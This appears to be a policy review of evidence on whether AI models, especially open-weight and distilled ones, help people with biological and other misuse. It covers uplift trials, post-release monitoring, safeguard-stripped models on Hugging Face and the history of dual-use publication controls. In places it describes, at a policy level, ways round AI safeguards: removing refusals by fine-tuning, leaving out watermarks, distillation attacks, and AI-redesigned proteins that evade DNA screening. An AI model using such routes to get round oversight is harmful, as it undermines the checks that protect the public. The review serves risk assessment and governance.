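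*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, a type of external safeguard. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

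The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. They also provided the laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to find. The results therefore don't show whether anyone could complete such a project alone.

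Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded:

Uplift = 4/77 − 5/76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

The AI group succeeded slightly less often than the group without AI, but two more successes in the AI group would have made the uplift positive. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. At the top of that range, AI would roughly double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%.

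### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates for the two groups, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily miss a moderate effect.

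A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The researchers calculated it after the trial, using the internet group's actual success rate:

| Effect of AI on the odds of success | Success rate with AI, if 6.6% without | Chance of detecting it | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | About 12% | 36% | 64% |
| Tripled | About 17% | 73% | 27% |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this one had.

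Even the top of the trial's confidence interval, 6.9 points, is well below the 15 points that the forecasters expected. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

### Signs of partial help

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant:

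| Task | Difference with AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells (core) | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But this comparison is less convincing than it looks, because it leaves out people who stopped coming and the researchers didn't adjust for having tested several tasks.

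Hong and colleagues also counted how many people got through each of the 22 stages across four tasks. The count was higher in the AI group for 21 of the stages. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, describes this overall pattern as a positive trend. However, the stages aren't independent, because a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

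After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Combining the tasks makes better use of limited data but assumes that AI's effects on them are related. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial didn't establish one.

### Why the models didn't help more

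The result could mean that laboratory skill was the obstacle, in which case better models might not help much, or that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyzes the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, and its findings at least partly support the second explanation.

The DNA task began with planning that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several options and later used the wrong ones. A reanalysis found that only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

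The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It does show that much of the failure came before the hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written questions badly. They think trials with newer models might find more uplift. However, 17 of the 29 people with workable plans still failed, and better planning advice alone wouldn't have helped them.

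How participants used the models may also have affected their results. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help with troubleshooting. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's confidence in the models fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

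### Larger effects on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, using AI models from about the same period. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks and mostly worked under only one of these conditions.

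Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The researchers describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is nearer 3.5, which is still a large effect. The confidence interval excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no benefit.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores for comparison. On one test of practical virology, they scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3% and a model by itself scored 49.2%. The novices seem to have ignored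 or misused a lot of correct advice.

AI didn't help on one set of tasks, for which participants had received the main scientific paper they needed. Those with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without. The researchers suspect that the paper already provided much of the help a model could have given. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result needs some caution. Still, it fits O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model adds less when someone already has the right document.

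Almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. If the safeguards barely hindered their work, removing them would have added little to their scores. Removal may matter more for openly harmful requests, which models are more likely to refuse.

### Trials of written plans

Some trials ask people to write plans, a task between answering test questions and doing laboratory work. In the largest of these trials, a team mostly from Amazon had 527 non-experts plan fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The team found no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans as containing expert-level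 instruction. Only the radiological plans met the team's standard for material uplift. Amazon added safeguards, and a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold.

The finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out a smaller benefit. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used AI to revise an earlier plan. The people who revised their plans had a second day as well as a model, and nobody revised without AI for comparison. That design would tend to exaggerate AI's effect on revisions, but the biology results still did not meet the threshold.

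Anthropic found larger improvements in its 2025 tests, of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4, according to Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note that the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but also that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants. In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people who had doctorates in biology. Average scores on one task were 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, though even the best plan wasn't fully workable.

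The trial most relevant to open-weight models is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty novices wrote plans with either Beam, the company's new open-weight model, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The median score was zero with both, which makes any difference between the models hard to see. The trial had no internet-only group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Beam also has about 501 billion parameters, making it much larger than a distilled model that runs on a gaming card.

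### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups of novices | Written plans | Scores 1.70 and 2.53 times as high with AI |
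| Gupta and colleagues | 139 novices (biology only) | Written plans | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Written plans | Median of zero with both models |

The type of task probably explains most of the difference in results between the two largest novice studies of mid-2025 models, both using models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A correct answer from the model can complete a task on a computer, but in a laboratory it is one step among many, and a later mistake can cancel its benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across such different tasks, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

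Experts could gain more than novices from the same model, even though they start from a higher level, because they can spot bad advice and ask better questions. The review suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a small improvement could matter more because they have the staff and equipment to use it. Published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, leaving a serious gap in the evidence about experts.

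Trials of newer models have generally found larger gains from AI, but they differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the model. RAND's study of attack planning, which used models from summer 2023, found no significant difference between teams with and without AI. Anthropic found clear gains in 2025 and 2026, but the 2026 participants were experts. Amazon's null result for biology also shows that later trials don't always find larger gains.

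### What the trials imply for distilled models

These trials can set a rough upper limit on the uplift from some distilled models. If one model is better than another at everything a task requires, and people can use it without restrictions, the weaker model should help the same people no more. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial were stronger overall than the distilled models DeepSeek had released that January, so the distilled models probably wouldn't have helped the participants more, even without safeguards.

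The trial is imprecise enough that the limit still allows for an uplift of several percentage points. The limit also depends on the stronger models having answered freely. Turning off safety classifiers leaves any refusal training in place, so an altered student might answer questions that the closed models declined. Extra training could also make a weaker model slightly better at one task, as OpenAI's altered gpt-oss was at practical laboratory know-how.

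The 2025 trial can't set an upper limit on how much the best distilled models of late 2026 could help people with biological work. Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a gaming graphics card lag the leading models by six to twelve months. If that estimate still holds, someone at home can now run a model that does better on general tests than those in the trial. Small models tend to be worse at specialist knowledge, so this advantage may not carry over fully to biology. Hong and colleagues caution against using their trial's results as a worst-case estimate.

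The large gains on computer-based tasks also do not show how much a distilled model would help with laboratory work, because the participants used several of the strongest models available and did not have to make anything physical.

METR's commentary, by a co-author of the laboratory trial, proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial finds a problem, the developer can tighten the safeguards. The commentary acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, including open-weight models, so the evidence for those has to come before release.

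A trial of a stronger closed model could indicate how much open models might soon help people with biological work, but only if the results arrive before open models catch up. Hong and colleagues started their trial in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, almost eight months later. The best open-weight models are now about three to seven months behind closed ones, so a trial on that schedule would probably finish too late for them, though it might be in time for small distilled models, which are further behind. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and considers adding another model fairly straightforward once the participants are in place. Researchers could give a distilled model to an extra group in the next trial, but they would need far more than 77 people per group to detect a modest effect.

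## What has been observed after models are released

Trials cover a few models at a time and use prepared tasks, so it would also help to know how people use models after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can observe some of this use, but the publisher of an open-weight model sees almost nothing after people download it.

A hosting company sees every request and can block it. Once the weights are public, Tse and colleagues write, developers can't even trace a known case of misuse back to its source. Other observers each see a small part of what happens:

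| Observer | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Company running a closed model | Requests, answers and account details | What the user does elsewhere, and often why |
| Site hosting downloadable weights | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | How anyone uses a downloaded copy |
| Publisher of the weights | Download counts and the modified versions that people choose to share | Private copies and private use |
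| Victim or investigator | The harm, and sometimes the attacker's computer | Which model helped, if any did |

### What a company sees when it runs the model

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts, and the company used what it learned to improve its detection systems.

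Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) highlights a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign and what Anthropic says were attempts by Chinese AI companies to extract and copy Claude's abilities.

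A company that hosts a model can sometimes detect misuse before it harms anyone. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes nine political influence campaigns that used networks of fake social media accounts. Social media companies can detect such a campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built."

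A company that can see a request can't always tell its purpose. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have genetically altered a mosquito-borne virus. Such work could help scientists develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times article, describes several cases of scientists using Claude for this kind of research and reports that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. The company could still refuse to help, and it could share what it knew with the authorities. If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, nobody outside their laboratory would have known about the requests.

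The threat report doesn't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it could only choose from those it had detected. Apart from one case of unauthorised distillation, none of the cases involved its newer Fable or Mythos-class models. That could be because those models have stronger safeguards, had been in use for less time, or were misused without anyone noticing.

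The report can't establish whether serious attackers prefer closed models, because it covers only people who used Claude and not those who chose a model that nobody was monitoring. The suspected state-sponsored groups it describes used Claude despite the risk of being caught, perhaps because it was more capable or more convenient than the open-weight alternatives.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers can also weaken a closed model's refusals if the company hosting it lets them fine-tune it. However, the company still controls the altered model and can delete it.

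### How modified models spread

Most public information about open-weight models comes from the sites that distribute them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, which had over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because an automated system may download the same model many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people.

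Two studies have counted models on Hugging Face whose uploaders advertise having removed the safeguards or trained the model not to refuse. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but fewer than 8% had more than 10,000, so a small minority accounts for most of the downloads.

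10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and uses a language model to separate original modified models from copies. It counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Most of the remaining entries were blends of several models. The two studies searched and counted differently, so the difference between their totals doesn't measure growth.

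At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and most of them published only one, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The number of originals produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after the process became easier in late 2025. About 41% of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a range that includes two of DeepSeek's distilled models. These counts cover language models of all kinds, so they don't show how many were distilled reasoning models.

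10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that uses such models and found 1,643 applications. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, a category that covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16% each.

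New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before the number of modified models jumped, and coincided with improvements to a service that makes models easy to install. Convenience therefore seems to matter more than the number of modified models available.

### Whether licence terms survive

Some developers attach terms that forbid harmful uses, but many don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which place few limits on use, and about 21% have some kind of acceptable-use policy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) likewise finds that over 60% of the licences reported on Hugging Face are permissive. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that downloads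 have shifted towards models whose licences include acceptable-use policies, though a few very popular models could account for the shift.

Terms that forbid harmful uses often disappear when someone adapts a model. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million model pages on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and traced 133,812 of their descendants, each made through one or more changes such as fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation.

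The share of descendants that still showed restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would still show them after three steps. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from public information which terms applied. An outsider could do this for 38% of models after one step and 9% after seven, but for more than half at some steps in between.

Xu and colleagues emphasise the seven-step limit, which they call a "governance horizon". The loss at the first step probably matters more in practice, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* finds that only 7% of downloads go to models two or more steps removed from an original model.

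Restrictive licences on Python packages also weaken after the first step or two, but then level off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to packages recording their dependencies in machine-readable form. When someone fine-tunes a model, its abilities carry over in the weights, but its licence terms carry over only if the new uploader restates them.

The study measured only what was visible on one site, and a missing notice doesn't cancel a legal obligation. Notices won't stop criminals, but honest businesses can learn from them what they may do, and platforms can cite them as grounds for removing a model. These are their main uses.

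### Harms that people have traced to open weights

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of why AI systems are hard to monitor after release. The study drew on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Because people use these models in a decentralised way, there may be no organisation able to monitor them.

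Many of the other difficulties apply to all AI systems. No central body exists for reporting incidents, and the existing databases use different criteria. Companies have little incentive to report problems, so which incidents become known depends heavily on news coverage. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to study whatever has data available. Rao and colleagues collected expert opinions and published findings, so they explain why cases are missed but don't estimate how many.

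The best-documented harm from open weights is the use of image generators to make sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. A participant in the NIST workshops said that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations aren't monitoring for it.

For language models, the evidence is mostly about tools and intentions. The 411 malicious applications are evidence of what their developers wanted the software to do, but not of whether it worked or harmed anyone. Cases are hard to trace because a fraudulent email written by a model on someone's laptop looks much like any other. A hosted service can add a hidden mark to the text it generates, but Tse and colleagues note that someone running an open-weight model can leave such marks out. There doesn't seem to be a public case of investigators finding that an open-weight model helped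 with a biological attack.

### Do few known cases mean the risk is low?

The number of known cases depends on much more than the number of actual ones:

Known cases = actual cases × share detected × share traced to a model × share made public

To infer from a small number of known cases that criminals rarely use open-weight models for fraud, we would need at least a rough idea of what shares of cases are detected, traced to a model and made public. Nobody seems to have measured these shares. Suppose that criminals use open-weight models in 200 frauds in a year. If victims or police detect half of the frauds, investigators trace 2% of those to a model, and half of the traced cases become public, there would be one known case. There could also be one known case because there was only one fraud and somebody happened to investigate it well.

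Inferring safety from a lack of observed harm works better for harms that are too large to miss. People would probably notice a major biological attack, even if they never learned which model had helped. DeepSeek published its first distilled models almost two years ago, and if they had made such attacks frequent, we would probably know by now. But if attacks happened on average once a decade, there would still be about an 82% chance of seeing none in two years. The lack of observed attacks is therefore only weak evidence against a low rate, which could still be unacceptable if each attack killed many people.

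A good record also has to come from models like the ones we are worried about, but most of the past two years' experience comes from models weaker than those available now. Ortutay quotes Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this with certainty about its current models. If open-weight models reach the same level, their earlier record will become less reassuring.

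### Does poor visibility mean the risk is high?

Being unable to see how people use a released model makes an estimate of its risk less certain, but not higher. Nobody can see how people use a textbook at home either, and we don't usually conclude that textbooks are dangerous. Showing that the risk is high would require separate evidence that some people want to cause serious harm, that a model without safeguards would help them substantially, and that they can get whatever else they need.

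The evidence differs between cyberattacks and biology. The GitHub study shows that some people want models for hacking and fraud, and tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that recent open-weight models have real hacking skills. Concern about cyberattacks therefore doesn't depend on assuming that misuse goes unseen. In biology, the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. The modified models on Hugging Face provide little evidence about whether people intend biological harm, since many people who want a model that doesn't refuse are interested in fiction, role-play or security work.

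Poor visibility after release justifies more caution about releases that nobody can undo. Two models with the same estimated risk can call for different decisions if one is hosted and the other is downloadable, because an error in the hosted model's estimate is easier to discover and correct.

Better information could reduce the uncertainty. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly shared modified versions, setting up shared warning systems, and using abuse of similar closed models as a guide to what people may be doing with open ones. The last method assumes that the two groups of users behave alike, which is doubtful because people with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid a hosted service. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers, since AI companies cannot collect this evidence themselves.

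### What can still be done after release

Hosting sites have more power over public copies than the original developer does. They can remove models, close accounts and check who is uploading or downloading. Tse and colleagues describe the main remaining means of control as identity checks and usage monitoring by these sites and by companies that build on the models.

Removing the thousands of modified models is more practical than their number might suggest, because a few accounts do much of the copying. One of the three largest accounts, which made 11% of the compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models after 10a Labs collected its data. Closing another would do more collateral damage, because most of the more than 26,000 models it has converted are ordinary ones.

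10a Labs concludes that taking down one upload leaves the model available from other sources. Companies can also add to the available copies, as when one commercial service commissioned a modified model and other users then published 73 repackaged versions of it.

The GitHub study supports Bengio and colleagues' view that takedowns still hinder casual misusers. Of the applications in the study, 43% mentioned the easy-install service in their instructions and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. If many developers use whatever is easiest to install, removing modified models from convenient places should deter some of them.

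Platforms could also stop licence terms from disappearing. Xu and colleagues simulated rules that fill in missing licence information. One rule gave each model the strictest terms of the models it came from. It didn't move the seven-step limit when applied to up to half of the incomplete pages, because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. Another rule required every model to have declared terms and assumed restrictive ones where nothing was known. It moved the limit to an average of 8.5 steps when applied to half of the incomplete pages and 19.8 when applied to three quarters. Such a rule would make the records more complete, but it wouldn't control what people do with the models.

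Tracing a model's origin can help after something has gone wrong. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can sometimes work out which original a modified model came from. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that they still make anonymous misuse harder. Both methods usually require a suspect model to examine, and they identify the model's origin, not its user.

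Distillation makes it harder to trace a student model to its teacher because the student has its own weights, so a mark hidden in the teacher's weights wouldn't normally appear in it. The link may be visible only if the student's developer discloses it. Anthropic's report includes what it calls an industrial-scale attempt to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which the company could detect because the requests went through its servers. If someone published a student trained this way, Anthropic couldn't monitor its use in the same way.

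According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after an open release. The code therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

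## How biology has restricted dangerous publications

A scientific journal can't recall a paper after people have read it, just as a developer can't recall released model weights. Biologists have therefore argued for over twenty years about whether to hold back research that could help someone start an epidemic, who should decide, and how people with a good reason to see the details could still get them. Restrictions on finished papers have usually lasted months rather than years. The US government has gradually shifted its attention to the research itself, before there is anything to publish.

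Most of these arguments concern dual-use research, which produces knowledge people could use to help or to harm. A study of how a virus spreads might improve vaccines and also show someone how to make the virus more dangerous.

### The editors' statement of 2003

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Scientists and politicians began to ask whether journals were publishing research they shouldn't. In February 2003, a group of editors and scientists responded with a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and that the journal should then ask for changes or refuse to publish it.

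The editors' promise had no legal force. They set no common test for when a paper was too dangerous to publish, and an author could take a rejected paper to another journal. Editors also see a paper only after the experiment is over, when the authors' colleagues, their funders and perhaps a conference audience already know the result.

The following year, the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to advise it on dual-use research. The board faced its hardest case in 2011.

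### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Two teams altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, as the agency's director confirmed in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012).

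The government asked NSABB whether the journals should publish, but the board could only advise. According to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012), the board's advice went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and the health department then consulted the rest of the government. The journals were free to ignore the resulting advice, although few editors would do so lightly.

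In late 2011, the board recommended that both teams publish their general finding but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It thought the finding was important, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and health officials needed the warning. But it thought publishing the papers in full had significant potential for harm, according to Asia Research News' *Comment*, which summarises the explanation the board gave early in 2012.

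The plan depended on getting the missing details to people who needed them, such as officials watching for similar changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a workable way to do this. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes a "pressing need" for a system of controlled access and says that many obstacles were legal. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from almost everyone, including health officials in the countries where the virus was common.

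In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume until January 2013, shortly before the US government released further rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens.

### Why the board changed its advice

In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought experts together to discuss the studies. The researchers presented unpublished data and later revised their papers. The organisation advised publishing both in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

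NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It read the revised papers, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. This time all its voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

The majority gave several reasons:

- The revised papers didn't seem to give anyone the means to cause harm soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to combine easy spread with high lethality.
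- New information about the virus in the wild suggested that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose vaccines.
- Other countries might see redaction as the United States keeping useful health information from them, which could damage cooperation on flu.

The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's results disagreed with the central factual claim, because they thought his paper did contain information that someone could misuse in the near term. They also doubted that the paper would help much with surveillance, because viruses in nature might change in other ways, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

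Both groups had read the same paper and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about whether the paper was immediately dangerous. A vote can decide what to do in such a case without showing who was right. Any system that sorts information by danger will face similar disagreements, and most journals could not assemble as much expertise as the board had.

The majority's support did not extend to information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. NSABB said the authors should not add such information, and it would want to reconsider the question if a later paper contained it.

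According to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, the health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April 2012. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also told Fouchier that sending his paper to a journal outside the European Union counted as exporting sensitive technology, so he needed a licence under rules that normally cover goods such as machine parts and chemicals. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

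Export licensing was the only point in the dispute at which an official could legally have stopped publication. The American board could only try to persuade people, but an exporter who ignores a licensing rule can face prosecution. In 2013, a Dutch court ruled that Fouchier had needed an export licence and rejected the argument that an exemption for basic research covered his work. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

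Export law is poorly suited to restricting dangerous publications. It controls where information goes, so a scientist could in principle share a paper freely with colleagues in one country but break the law by sending it to another. It also gives officials little help in weighing the paper's danger against its usefulness to health services.

### What the dispute achieved

The board's first recommendation came about four and a half months before Kawaoka's paper appeared and six months before Fouchier's. Ordinary review and revision would have taken some of that time, so security concerns probably delayed the papers by less.

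The general finding was public before the board gave any advice, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011. The argument then made both studies far better known. Other scientists therefore knew that the experiment was possible, which can be the most useful thing to learn about a difficult project. NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to consider similar work.

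Research suffered mostly from the year-long pause, which the scientists had chosen. The pause gave governments time to write rules but also delayed work that might have helped with surveillance. Nobody is known to have misused either paper in the fourteen years since, though this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe.

The board's months of work on the two papers led it to conclude that dual-use problems should be identified and managed early in a project, rather than once the manuscript is finished. This conclusion had more effect than its advice on the papers.

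### A toxin without its sequence

In October 2013, two scientists at California's public health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they had found in a baby with botulism. They withheld its genetic sequence because their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not work against the toxin. Anyone who made the toxin from a published sequence would then have had a poison without a treatment. The scientists, who planned to release the sequence when a treatment existed, consulted several US government agencies, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the paper without it.

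The sequence stayed private for a little over a year, until scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the microbe's genome in late 2014. In 2015, a group led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin.

Withholding the sequence was reasonable given the information the authors had in 2013. They had a specific danger in mind and a condition for ending the secrecy, both of which the H5N1 plan lacked. But the only reason for secrecy was the claim about antitoxins, which other specialists could not test without the sequence or samples of the microbe. Such a restriction can therefore last longer than it should because few people are able to find the mistake. Sharing samples quickly with a few outside laboratories would have reduced this problem at little risk.

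### The horsepox paper

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta re-created horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, with funding from an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer vaccine. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and reporters covered it in July 2017. At least two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its dual-use committee concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

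Critics argued that the paper would make it easier to re-create smallpox, which the world had eradicated. Evans replied that scientists already knew such work was possible, and that it was better for governments to face this than ignore it.

The journals followed the 2003 statement fairly well. Several sets of editors considered the risk, and at least one put the paper before a specialist committee. The paper was still published in full, because an author needs only one journal to accept it. If five journals each had an independent 70% chance of refusing a paper on security grounds, the chance that all five would refuse it would be only about 17%.

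US rules on dual-use research didn't apply because the work was privately funded and took place in Canada, and horsepox wasn't among the pathogens the rules then covered.

### Sharing the details with approved researchers

A modest form of the controlled-access system that NSABB wanted in 2012 appeared in October 2025. It came from a study of companies that make DNA to order and use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous pathogens. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software failed to recognise them.

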